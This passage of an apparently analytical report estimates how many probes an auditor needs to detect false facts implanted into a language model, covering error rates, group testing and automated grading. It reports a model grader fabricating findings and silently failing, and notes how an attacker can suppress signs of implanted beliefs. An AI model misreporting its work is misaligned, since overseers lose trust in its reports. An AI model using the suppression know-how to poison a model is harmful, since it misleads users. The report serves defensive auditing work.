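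The damage looks too broad to represent careful tampering, so these results may overstate how easy an auditor's job would be. In one set of runs on a 9-billion-parameter model, 94% of facts one link away flipped, as did 75% of facts five links away. The researchers also trained two models on batches of 100 false facts and tested them on unrelated questions. Without any safeguard against forgetting, 77–90% of previously correct answers flipped in three of the four runs, and 9% flipped in the fourth. Any benchmark would expose a model in that state, whereas the models that Peng and colleagues corrupted scored almost as well as before. The flipped answers also don't repeat the planted claim, so an auditor could easily mistake them for ordinary errors.

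Assuming fifty spoiled answers per false fact is therefore optimistic. A more cautious assumption is that the list holds ten questions related to each false fact and that the model answers a third of them wrongly. If a direct question reveals a planted fact 80% of the time, and all these chances are independent, the auditor needs a little over 7,000 probes. That is still less than a quarter of the 32,400 needed if the planted facts didn't affect related answers.

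False facts can also surface in answers to questions that don't call for them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials. When asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model brought up Relyvrio and its supposed results. Asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs also often revealed the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents repeatedly described it as unexpected. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced the unprompted mentions, and starting each synthetic document with a special tag that the model wasn't trained to produce reduced them further, so an attacker can suppress much of this.

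### Whether to repeat a question or move on

A fact may still be corrupted when the model answers a probe correctly, so the auditor could ask about it again. If the two attempts are independent and each has a sensitivity of 0.8, both miss a corrupted fact with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so asking twice raises the sensitivity to 0.96. But it halves the number of facts covered by the same number of probes. For 95% detection, asking once about each fact takes about 32,400 probes. Asking twice means testing 26,965 facts, which takes about 53,900 probes.

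At any sensitivity s, testing a new fact is more useful than retesting an old one, because a second question about the same fact helps only if the first one failed. On a given corrupted fact, the first question adds s to the chance of exposure and the second adds s(1 − s), which is always less. The auditor should therefore repeat facts only after testing each one once. At a sensitivity of 0.2, for instance, one question per fact gives an 89% chance of detection, and about 36,800 second questions raise it to 95%, for a total of about 136,800 probes.

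This assumes that a repeat costs as much as a new fact. A repeat may be far cheaper if the auditor must pay an expert to establish each true answer. Asking a repeat is worthwhile when it costs less than 1 − s times as much as a new fact. That threshold is 20% of the cost of a new fact at a sensitivity of 0.8, and 70% at 0.3.

Repeats are also less useful in practice because their results are correlated. A model that gives the right answer once will probably give it again. In the reasoning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models switched between the true and the false version partway through an answer at most 10% of the time. Translating the questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean left the rate of false answers unchanged. That rate is an average across questions, but it suggests that rewording a question won't change the results much.

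If ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same corrupted fact, both fail with probability

(1 − s)² + ρ·s(1 − s).

If one probe has a sensitivity of s = 0.8 and the answers to two probes have a correlation of 0.5, asking twice raises the sensitivity only to 0.88. With perfect correlation it stays at 0.8, because the model then always gives the false answer on some corrupted facts and never on the others.

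Correlation between answers about the same fact doesn't hurt an auditor who asks about each fact only once. If eight of the ten corrupted facts always show up when probed and two never do, the auditor needs about 31,200 probes, slightly fewer than if each of the ten showed up 80% of the time. Repeating the same questions would never expose those two facts.

When one question fails to reveal an implanted fact, a second is more likely to succeed if it takes a different form. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it. An auditor who asked only for the critique would have missed the corruption, which a plain physics problem would have exposed.

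## How can an auditor tell an implanted error from an ordinary one?

An auditor has to examine suspicious wrong answers individually, because counting them can't separate implanted errors from ordinary ones. Even then, the evidence is often circumstantial. The counts so far assumed that the model gets every uncorrupted question right. If it instead gets 5% of them wrong, the roughly 25,900 random probes in the running example return about 1,300 ordinary errors and, on average, 2.6 corrupted facts, so only about one wrong answer in 500 is implanted.

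### How often models make ordinary errors

A 5% error rate is realistic for a good model in late 2026, though the figure depends heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall on hard questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error rate is accuracy minus net score. In early November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and answered only about 5% wrongly. It got fewer right than Claude Fable 5.1 but far more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

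A list of everyday facts should produce fewer errors than a test that deliberately leaves out easy questions. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three cheaper or older models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims and couldn't settle 30.5%, so they contradicted only about 1%. That error rate is low, but a model that chooses its own subjects can leave out those it would write about less accurately.

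An auditor also can't assume that similar models have similar error rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models answer wrongly instead of declining when a question is beyond their knowledge. GPT-4.1 did so 98–99% of the time and the smallest GPT-5 models 3–4%, although all of them came from OpenAI.

### Why counting errors fails

The obvious test is to ask whether a model makes more errors than a clean one would. Statisticians treat this as a sparse-mixture problem. Let P0 be the distribution of answers to uncorrupted facts, including ordinary errors, and P1 the distribution of answers to corrupted ones. If α is the prevalence, a random probe draws its answer from the mixture

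Q = (1 − α)P0 + αP1.

For a clean model α is zero, and the auditor has to decide from m answers whether it is larger. (The earlier formulas used p and n for α and m.)

How hard this is depends on how different the two kinds of answer look. The usual measure is the chi-square distance,

ρ² = Σ P1(y)²/P0(y) − 1,

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y. Suppose the auditor records only whether each answer is right or wrong, uncorrupted facts produce wrong answers 5% of the time, and corrupted facts always do. Then ρ² = 1/0.05 − 1 = 19, and ρ is about 4.36.

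What matters for detection is the product α·ρ·√m. In this example it is the number of standard deviations by which the corrupted facts raise the error count. With 25,900 probes it comes to 0.07, so the extra errors disappear in the normal variation from one sample to the next. To detect corruption 95% of the time while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models, the auditor needs a shift of 3.29 standard deviations, and therefore

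m ≈ (3.29/(αρ))² ≈ 57 million probes.

Settling for 80% detection reduces this to about 32 million. The list holds only 100,000 facts, and asking about each one repeatedly doesn't help, because the answers are not independent evidence.

If the auditor asks about every fact on the list once, a clean model makes about 5,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 69. A model with ten corrupted facts makes about 5,009.5. Counting errors would detect the corruption about 7% of the time, barely better than flagging 5% of models at random.

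A cleverer rule for reading the same right-or-wrong answers can't do much better. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, prove that for any test that flags a clean model with probability τ,

chance of detection ≤ τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

With τ = 0.05 and all 100,000 facts tested, the limit is about 12%. A separate formula for a fixed, unknown set of corrupted items also gives about 12% for ten corrupted facts.

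Even these poor odds hold only if the auditor knows the clean error rate exactly. If the true rate is 5.1% and the auditor believes it is 5%, a clean model makes 100 more errors than expected, about ten times as many as the corruption adds.

### When graded scores help

The theory of sparse mixtures goes back to Yuri Ingster's work in the 1990s. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) developed a test that doesn't require the user to know how many measurements have shifted, or by how much. The name "higher criticism" comes from John Tukey's notes for a 1976 course.

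Higher criticism first gives each measurement a p-value, the chance that an unshifted item would produce a reading at least that extreme. If nothing has shifted, about 1% of the p-values fall below 0.01, 2% below 0.02, and so on. The test compares the number of p-values below each cutoff with the number expected and takes the largest excess, measured in standard deviations. When answers are only right or wrong, just one cutoff is useful, and the test amounts to counting errors.

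An auditor can learn more when each probe returns a graded score, such as one based on the probability the model gives the true answer. Suppose the scores for uncorrupted facts follow a bell curve, and ten facts on a list of 100,000 are corrupted. By Donoho and Jin's theory, the auditor can detect the corruption if it shifts those ten scores by more than about 2.7 standard deviations, but can pick out individual corrupted facts only if the shift exceeds about 4.3. Between these thresholds, the auditor could establish that the model is corrupted but couldn't identify any of the false facts. The theory describes very long lists, so the thresholds are only a rough guide here, and the auditor would have to score the entire list.

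Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the theory beyond normal distributions. But as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out, the original form of higher criticism assumes that the distribution of clean measurements is known. An auditor would need to know how often a clean model produces extreme readings, which is where data are scarcest.

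### A test on leaked benchmark questions

Shihab and colleagues applied the theory to benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. The audit has the same structure as one for false facts, with leaked questions in place of corrupted facts, but it uses a different signal. They used scores based on the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, since models usually assign higher probability to text from their training data.

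For any score f, they define its efficacy as

e = |average of f on seen items − average on unseen items| / standard deviation on unseen items.

Efficacy cannot exceed ρ, and an auditor can estimate efficacy in advance from examples whose status is known. To get such examples, the researchers split collections of text at random, trained small open models on one half and withheld the other. They measured efficacy on some of the examples and used it to predict how often an audit of the rest would succeed. In six earlier experiments with ready-made models, the predictions explained 83–98% of the variation in detection rates.

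The simple formula for the number of probes did much worse. It is the formula behind the 57 million figure, with e in place of ρ and a detection target of 80%. In all nine experiments that passed the researchers' validity checks, the number of probes it gave achieved only 1% to 74% detection. That number was typically about 60% of what the audit needed.

The remedy was to simulate the whole audit on the known examples, adding probes until the simulation succeeded often enough. In eight of nine experiments, this method gave between one and two times the number of probes needed and detected the contamination 78.5–92% of the time. In the ninth, it gave no number. The formula had given 22 probes for that experiment, and they detected the contamination 1% of the time.

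The limit on detection also applies to false facts, because it holds for any mixture of two kinds of answer, provided that the probes are independent and the corruption doesn't change the answers to uncorrupted questions. It's doubtful that implanted facts meet the second condition, because they can also make related answers wrong. The advice to rehearse an audit on known examples applies to false facts too.

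The measured efficacies don't cast doubt on the 57 million figure. They describe how models with at most 1.4 billion parameters react to text they have seen, and the researchers ran no tests that relied on answers alone. Their planning experiments also assumed that a fifth of the items were contaminated, 2,000 times the prevalence in the running example. The nine failures don't cast much doubt on the figure either. They probably arose because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate with a few dozen probes, though the researchers didn't isolate the cause. The approximation is accurate with millions of right-or-wrong answers.

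An auditor who practices on implanted facts could also repeat a flaw in the six earlier experiments. In those experiments, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model. The same problem would arise if an auditor implanted false claims about obscure events and compared them with true claims about famous ones, because a score that seemed to detect corruption might only be detecting obscurity.

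### Screening and then confirming

Counting errors fails because an ordinary error and a corrupted fact look the same when the auditor records only "wrong." But if corrupted facts produce some result that uncorrupted facts never do, ρ becomes infinite. One such result then proves corruption, so the audit again needs only enough probes to hit one corrupted fact. Confirmation is meant to get the auditor as close to this case as possible.

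The auditor first screens the wrong answers with automated checks, such as rephrasing the question. An expert then examines the remaining answers by hand. The last column of the table shows how reliable the expert must be for the whole audit to flag a clean model as corrupted at most 5% of the time.

| False-alarm rate after screening | Ordinary errors left in 25,886 probes | Share of suspicious answers that are corrupted | Highest tolerable rate of mistaken confirmations |
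|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no screening) | 1,294 | 0.2% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1% | 259 | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 9% | 1 in 500 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 50% | 1 in 50 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the expert has to check about 26 ordinary errors and two or three corrupted facts, which takes a few days. Without screening, the workload is 50 times as large, and an expert who mistakenly confirmed one in 100 ordinary errors as implanted would almost certainly accuse a clean model of corruption. Even with 26 errors to check, the same expert would accuse a clean model 23% of the time.

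Counting the suspicious answers would still not be enough at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because by the formula it would take about 1.1 million probes. Counting starts to work when false alarms are about as rare as corrupted facts. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, testing the whole list gives about 10 suspicious answers for a clean model and 20 for a corrupted one. An auditor who reports corruption at 16 or more suspicious answers would catch the corrupted model about 93% of the time and wrongly flag the clean one about 5% of the time.

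Like any follow-up test, screening lowers sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the audit needs 32,400 probes and leaves about 1,620 ordinary errors to check by hand. Suppose a strict screen removes 98% of those errors but also 20% of the corrupted facts that the probes found. Sensitivity then falls to 0.64, and the number of probes rises to about 40,400. Asking five follow-up questions about each wrong answer adds about 10,000 queries. The expert then has 40 ordinary errors to examine instead of 1,620. Since queries are usually much cheaper than an expert's time, the strict screen is probably the better choice.

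After confirming that an answer is false, the expert has to rule out ordinary causes. The answer may have been true last year, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may have confused two people with the same name. If no such explanation fits, the expert has reason to suspect tampering, but stronger proof has to come from elsewhere, such as planted documents in the training data. The developer may not need that proof to act, since a false maximum dose for a drug needs correcting whatever the cause.

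### Signs that an error was implanted

An auditor has to screen out 49 of every 50 ordinary errors to get from a 5% error rate to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Three signs could help, though nobody seems to have tested how well they work by comparing implanted and ordinary errors in the same model.

Consistency is probably the most useful clue. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, false facts fine-tuned into a model mostly survived challenges and translation. Many ordinary errors are less stable. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with cases where a model answers a question correctly and then gets a paraphrase of it wrong. Even easy questions can produce occasional mistakes. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam got 92.4% of the questions right every time.

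Suppose an unstable error recurs 30% of the time when the auditor rephrases the question. The chance that it recurs in all five independent follow-ups is about 0.2%, so the screen removes nearly all such errors.

But some ordinary errors are stable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes some inconsistent answers, but also recurring faults, such as presenting outdated information as current or applying one part of the UK's rules to the whole country. A model that learned an outdated rule will keep repeating it. If a tenth of ordinary errors are that stable, about 130 of the 1,300 will persist however the auditor rephrases the question, five times as many as the 0.1% target allows.

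Confidence is a weaker sign. An auditor can tell the model to say when it doesn't know, which turns many bad guesses into abstentions. Implanting a fact trains the model to give a particular answer, so it should often still make the false claim under this instruction. But Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned model sometimes declined to answer, and an auditor who ignored abstentions would miss those cases. The model may also prefer some planted answers only slightly over the true ones, which makes them look like guesses. And it can be very confident in an ordinary error, especially if the error is a widespread misconception.

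The third sign is disagreement with other models. If several models from different developers give the same false answer, the most likely cause is an error in web text they all learned from. Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, sometimes even after its fact-checkers had written about them. A false answer that only one model gives is more suspicious, though it may still be an innocent error. Shared errors can also be implanted, because an attacker who posts false claims on many websites can reach every developer who collects text from them. An auditor who dismisses shared errors will miss such an attack. A reference model, if one exists, is a better comparison than other developers' models.

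The signs are unlikely to be independent. For example, a model tends to repeat a widespread misconception both consistently and confidently. Multiplying the signs' separate success rates would therefore overstate how well they work together.

### Mistakes in grading

Grading 25,900 answers by hand would cost too much, so the auditor will probably use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes will affect the count. If the grader marks 1% of correct answers as wrong, it adds about 250 false alarms. If it accepts 10% of the implanted answers as correct, sensitivity falls by a tenth and the number of probes needed rises by about 11%.

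A model auditing documents can miss most of the errors planted in them. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) altered 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine. Each received a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain." They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the alterations in 60 of the papers. It found 3 of 6 when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in small batches, and 4 of 144 across 48 papers in batches of eight.

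The model failed the large-batch tests without reporting it. It returned tables of findings, with page numbers and explanations, that listed absurdities such as a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers. In the smaller tests, it found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, which are closer to what an attacker would plant.

These rates don't transfer directly to grading. Finding an unmarked error in a long paper is much harder than comparing one short answer with a known correct one. The experiment used one older model and ran each test once. The model also had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so it may have failed to open them rather than failed to read them. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened.

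Their recommended safeguards still suit an audit well. The auditor should give the grader a few answers at a time, include the trusted text in the prompt, and use a simple program to check that any words the grader quotes appear in the model's answer and in the source. This check catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones. Mixing in answers whose correct grades are known would also let the auditor measure both kinds of grading error.

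The trusted source can be wrong too. If 0.1% of its entries are mistaken and the model answers those questions correctly, those entries alone will cause about 26 false alarms, as many as the screening target allows in total. Rephrasing the questions won't remove these false alarms, since the model will keep giving the same correct answers. Parekh and colleagues cite a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models searched technical documents for planted inconsistencies. Reviewers found that most of the unplanted problems the models flagged were real errors in the original papers, so the follow-up on a suspicious answer should include a second source.

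## Can one query test many facts at once?

An auditor can put about 20 short questions into one prompt, which cuts the 25,886 queries in the running example to about 1,300 but still leaves 25,886 answers to grade. A query that covers 20 facts and returns a single verdict would also reduce the grading. But at a 5% ordinary error rate, most such queries raise an alarm even when none of their facts is corrupted.

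### Dorfman's blood tests

Group testing began in the 1940s, when the US Army screened conscripts for syphilis. According to *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), Robert Dorfman noticed in 1943 that testing each man separately was wasteful, because nearly every test came back negative. He proposed mixing blood from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man in it separately.

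The best pool size balances the two rounds. With N items, d of them defective, it is √(N/d), which makes √(Nd) pools. At most d pools come back positive, so the total is at most

√(Nd) + d × √(N/d) = 2√(Nd).

If ten of 100,000 facts are corrupted, finding all ten takes 1,000 pooled tests of 100 facts each, then up to 1,000 individual tests. That is at most 2,000 tests, compared with 100,000 when testing facts one at a time. An auditor who only wants to detect corruption needs far fewer. If pooled tests make no errors, 259 randomly drawn pools of 100 cover 25,900 facts and have a 95% chance of including a corrupted one.

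In practice, pools tend to be small. Laboratories that pooled Covid-19 samples mostly used Dorfman's scheme, and the University of Cambridge tested its students in groups of around eight.

### The fewest tests that could work

If a pool of facts could be any size and its test never gave a wrong result, one test of the whole list would show whether any fact was corrupted. No single question to a language model does this, although comparing the whole model with a trusted copy comes closer.

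Identifying all ten corrupted facts takes more tests, and a counting argument gives the minimum. Each test has two possible results, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different patterns. Each possible set of corrupted facts needs its own pattern, and there are C(N, d) such sets, the number of ways to choose d facts from N. Hence

T ≥ log2 C(N, d).

In the running example, C(100,000, 10) is about 2.8 × 10^43, so the auditor needs at least 145 tests. With 140 tests, no scheme can identify all ten facts more than about 5% of the time.

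Binary splitting comes close to this minimum. The auditor tests the whole list, then half of it. If that half is clean, the other half must contain a corrupted fact. The auditor keeps splitting a half known to contain one until a single fact is left. Each test halves the search, so 17 tests after the first are enough to find one corrupted fact among 100,000. Removing that fact and repeating the search finds all ten in at most 181 tests. Aldridge and colleagues describe a refinement that first divides the list into ten parts, since early tests of the whole list are almost certain to detect corruption. This refinement needs at most 160 tests.

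Binary splitting is adaptive, meaning each pool depends on earlier results. An auditor who wants to run all the tests at once has to fix the pools in advance, which requires surprisingly few extra tests. Aldridge (2012) proved in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* that adaptive schemes obey the same lower bound as fixed ones. A simple fixed scheme puts each fact into 21 of about 320 pools at random, so that roughly half the pools are clean. The auditor clears every fact that appears in a clean pool and reports the rest as corrupted. An uncorrupted fact has about a one in two million chance of appearing only in bad pools, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of identifying exactly the ten corrupted facts.

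But each pool would hold about 6,600 facts, and no question to a language model can test that many.

### When pooled tests make mistakes

Random mistakes in the results raise the minimum only moderately. Suppose each result is wrong with probability ρ, whatever the pool contains. The lower bound becomes

T ≥ log2 C(N, d) / (1 − h(ρ)), where h(ρ) = −ρ log2 ρ − (1 − ρ) log2(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.05, the auditor needs at least 203 tests instead of 145. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, showed that two rounds can come close to this minimum. The first round tests random pools to produce a mostly correct shortlist. The second round tests each shortlisted item several times and takes the majority result, while also testing pools of the remaining items to find any the shortlist missed. Scarlett's formula, which describes very long lists, gives roughly 210 tests for the running example.

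These results assume that the number of sound items in a pool doesn't affect the error rate. Aldridge and colleagues call this the "only defects matter" property. They cite examples by Furon in which it fails and the number of tests can't stay within any fixed multiple of the counting bound. Ordinary errors break the assumption, because every uncorrupted fact in a pool is another chance of an innocent wrong answer. If f is the false-alarm rate for one fact, a clean pool of g facts raises an alarm with probability

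1 − (1 − f)^g.

Pooled tests can also make the opposite mistake and miss a defective item because of dilution. In a pooled syphilis test, too much healthy blood can push the signs of infection below the level that the test detects. In the model that Aldridge and colleagues use, each defective item in a pool goes unnoticed with a fixed probability. Corrupted facts are so rare that a small pool almost never contains two, so the pool's sensitivity is the probability that the query detects a single corrupted fact.

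### Many questions in one prompt

The easiest way to test many facts together is to write 20 questions in one prompt and ask for numbered answers. The auditor sees each answer separately, so this isn't strictly a pool. The advantage is that a wrong answer points to one fact, and the other 19 don't need retesting. With an ordinary error rate of 5%, the auditor sends 1,295 prompts and then asks each of the roughly 1,300 wrongly answered questions again on its own, for a total of about 2,600 queries.

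Developers use batch prompting, which puts several questions in one prompt, to avoid paying for the same instructions with every question. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) found that on a news-classification task, instructions made up 59.5% of the cost with one question per prompt and 8.4% with 16. The cost of the questions and answers stayed about the same. An auditor who asks short factual questions needs only brief instructions, so batching may save less money than the drop in queries suggests.

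How many questions a model can answer accurately in one prompt depends on how hard they are. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, three Qwen3 models kept nearly the same accuracy in batches of up to about 16 questions on news classification and eight on school mathematics, but did much worse in larger batches. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) reports no such loss in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. When the number of questions per prompt increased from one to 15, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, and reasoning fell from 2,950 to 710 tokens per question. Part of the gain came from questions on which the models had run out of tokens before answering when asked one at a time.

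In a stricter experiment, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put 3 to 20 questions into one prompt, using only questions that the model had already answered correctly in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on hard science questions fell by about seven percentage points in groups of ten. The models reasoned less about each question as the groups grew. Based on the typical trend in the study, a question in a group of 20 gets about a fifth of the reasoning it gets alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning. It held up on two of the eight datasets, one of which consisted of factual questions with one-word or numeric answers.

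That is encouraging for an auditor, because most of an auditor's direct questions are of this kind. But none of these models had implanted facts, so it is unknown whether a planted answer appears as often in a batch as it does alone. If batching halved the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.4, the auditor would need about 64,700 questions, which would fit into about 3,240 prompts. That is still a tenth of the 32,400 prompts needed when each prompt holds one question, but the auditor would have twice as many answers to grade.

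Questions in a batch can also affect one another. *JevBench* (2026) tested models that return decisions with probabilities, and 19 of them gave the same answer whatever else was in the request, because they process each question independently. Another model reads all the questions as one sequence, as a chatbot does with a batch, and reversing their order left its answers unchanged in only 13% of tests. An auditor should therefore shuffle the questions and repeat any suspicious one in a separate prompt.

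Mixing subjects in one query may also reduce accuracy. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), which describes a method for reasoning across a batch, reports the best accuracy with batches of 16 for spam detection but two to four for hard science questions. It suggests that dissimilar questions add noise, and questions drawn at random from a broad fact list are very dissimilar.

Batching the grading is riskier. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) had four models correct the grammar of 1 to 120 sentences per prompt. As the batches grew, a larger share of the corrections were right, but the models also missed a larger share of the errors. A grader that behaved the same way would raise fewer false alarms but miss more corrupted facts. This is another reason to grade only a few answers at a time, even when the auditor asks 20 questions at once.

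### One question built from many facts

A composite question combines several facts into one answer, which changes if any of them is false. For example, the auditor could ask for the sum of the atomic number of tin, the year the Berlin Wall fell and the number of players on a football team. The right answer is 50 + 1989 + 11 = 2050. A model that puts the fall of the wall in 1990 gives 2051. The question is a pool in Dorfman's sense, and the auditor has only one number to grade.

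Ordinary errors are the main obstacle. At a 5% error rate per fact, 64% of clean pools of 20 give a wrong total, because 0.95^20 is only 0.36. Covering 25,886 facts takes 1,295 pools, and about 830 of them raise an alarm. Checking each fact in those pools separately adds about 16,600 queries, which makes about 17,900 queries in all. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per fact, only 2% of clean pools raise an alarm, and about 1,800 queries are enough. The table gives the number of queries needed to clear a model with no corrupted facts, assuming a corrupted fact would always be detected.

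| False-alarm rate per fact | Clean pools of 20 that raise an alarm | Total queries, pools of 20 | Best pool size | Total queries at best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 17,900 | 5 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 18% | 6,000 | 11 | 5,100 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1,800 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1,350 | 100 | 520 |

Even with the best pool size, an auditor facing a 5% error rate saves little more than half the queries. The retests also turn up the same 1,300 or so ordinary errors that direct questions would, so pooling doesn't reduce the work of confirming suspicious answers.

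Measurements on real models follow this pattern. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (September 2026), Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues gave models several questions about one passage and a shared list of possible answers to match to them. Qwen3-32B got every question right in 35% of groups of three but only 9% of groups of six. Its accuracy on individual questions fell much less, from 70% to 64%. If the errors were independent, those accuracies would give 34% and 7%, so most of the decline comes from having more chances to fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 92% of individual questions correctly but got every question right in only 68% of groups of five. The study tested reading comprehension, so its error rates don't carry over to recalled facts.

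Getting the false-alarm rate down to 0.1% before pooling is difficult. The auditor asks the follow-up questions that screen out ordinary errors only after a wrong answer, so they can't prevent the initial alarm. The auditor could fill the pools with facts that models rarely get wrong, but those are mostly well-known facts, which are probably the hardest to corrupt.

The other weakness is dilution, because models often don't use implanted facts in multi-step answers, as in Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game. Suppose a composite question reveals a corrupted fact 20% of the time and a direct question 80%. With pools of 20 facts and a 5% error rate, a 95% chance of detection takes about 32,000 queries, nearly as many as the 32,400 needed with direct questions alone. The auditor then finds most of the corrupted facts by accident, because an ordinary error in the same pool triggers the retest. At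 a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even such weak pools are worth using, because one pass over the whole list takes about 7,000 queries and gives an 85% chance of detection.

A model can also know every fact and still combine them wrongly. In Swayne's *Relay-Bench* (2026), each problem chains 2 to 13 smaller ones, and the leading model, GPT-5.5, solved 43.3% of them. Those problems include coding, web searches and deliberate padding, so adding known numbers should be far easier, and newer models probably do better. But each time the model makes a mistake in the addition, the auditor has to ask another 20 questions. If the model writes out the individual numbers before adding them, the auditor can check those instead, but the composite question then becomes a batch with 20 answers to grade.

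For facts that aren't numbers, the auditor could put 20 true statements into one passage and see whether the model objects to any of them. A corrupted model should object to the statement that contradicts its planted fact. But models often don't object to such conflicts. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models a single false statement and asked for study resources or academic papers on it. Only 65.3% of the responses pushed back, and 29.4% mixed criticism with agreement, which would make them hard to grade. Asking directly whether the statement was true usually drew more pushback.

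Judging many statements together can also make a false one harder to detect. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzed an automatic fact-checker's errors and found that it tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting claims into parts before checking them raised accuracy on all five of its benchmarks. The gain was 25.8 points on complex scientific claims and 0.2 points on claims that were already simple. Both results concern checking claims against evidence, but a model that judges 20 statements from memory could easily make the same mistake.

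The auditor could instead ask how many of the 20 statements are true. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (2023) calls a test that returns a count "quantitative group testing". A count carries more information than a yes or no, but it doesn't help much here. At a 5% error rate, a clean pool has one wrong item on average and a pool with a corrupted fact has about two, and random variation easily hides that difference.

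### Long answers with every claim checked

An auditor can also ask for a long answer, such as an article about a drug, and check every claim in it. One query might then test 20 facts. Grading is harder than with short questions because the auditor has to split the text into claims and find the right entry in a trusted source for each one. *ElementCheck* (2026) notes that checking in such detail improves quality but takes more computation and time, and that the number of items to check grows rapidly as texts get longer.

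Automatic checkers miss many errors in long answers and raise many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions in six or seven sentences each. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim in the answers against 627 hand-verified records from European guidelines. The researchers examined all 606 claims that it flagged on the first pass and found that 284 were real errors. The checker was wrong about 235, and the other 87 agreed with a different source or version of the guidelines.

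A single run caught 36–41% of the real errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%. A doctor who did not know the system's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). A stronger checker might do better, but a second model agreed with only 74% of the 906 decisions it judged.

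A checker can still make these mistakes when it has the right evidence. In one set of tests in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), 56 of 62 errors occurred even though the checker had all the reference evidence. More elaborate search steps used two to nine times as many model calls and didn't improve accuracy. In a second set, missing evidence caused most of the errors. An auditor who already has a trusted answer for each listed fact doesn't need to search for evidence, but errors of judgment can still occur.

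In the running example, suppose the model states a planted claim 80% of the time when the subject comes up, and the checker catches 40% of false claims. The overall sensitivity is then 0.32, and the auditor needs to check about 80,900 claims, or roughly 4,000 answers with 20 claims each. This takes far fewer queries than asking 32,400 direct questions, but the auditor has to check two and a half times as many claims.

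This estimate also assumes that the answers cover the fact list evenly, which is unlikely because the prompt doesn't specify which facts to include. An article about a drug may describe its history and side effects but omit the maximum dose. The auditor can list the points to cover, but the request then becomes a batch of questions, which are easier to grade when answered separately.

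## When does choosing the next probe from earlier answers help?

Adaptive probing, in which earlier answers determine the next question, greatly reduces the number of probes needed to check a suspicious answer. It can also reduce the number needed to find the other corrupted facts after the first, but it rarely makes the first one easier to find. In the running example, the auditor still needs about 25,000 probes for a 95% chance of finding a corrupted fact, unless the model's answers about uncorrupted facts contain clues to where the corrupted ones are.

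### Stopping at the first hit

The simplest adaptive decision is when to stop. Ten corrupted facts divide a randomly ordered list into 11 stretches of uncorrupted facts, each (N − d)/(d + 1) = 9,090 facts long on average. The first corrupted fact therefore appears, on average, after

(N + 1)/(d + 1) = 100,001/11 ≈ 9,091 probes.

Audits vary widely around this average, and one in 20 needs more than 25,886 probes. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the average rises to about 11,400.

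Clearing a clean model still takes the full sample, so an auditor who expects one model in ten to be corrupted would save only about 7% of probes across all audits by stopping early.

### How long to question one suspicious fact

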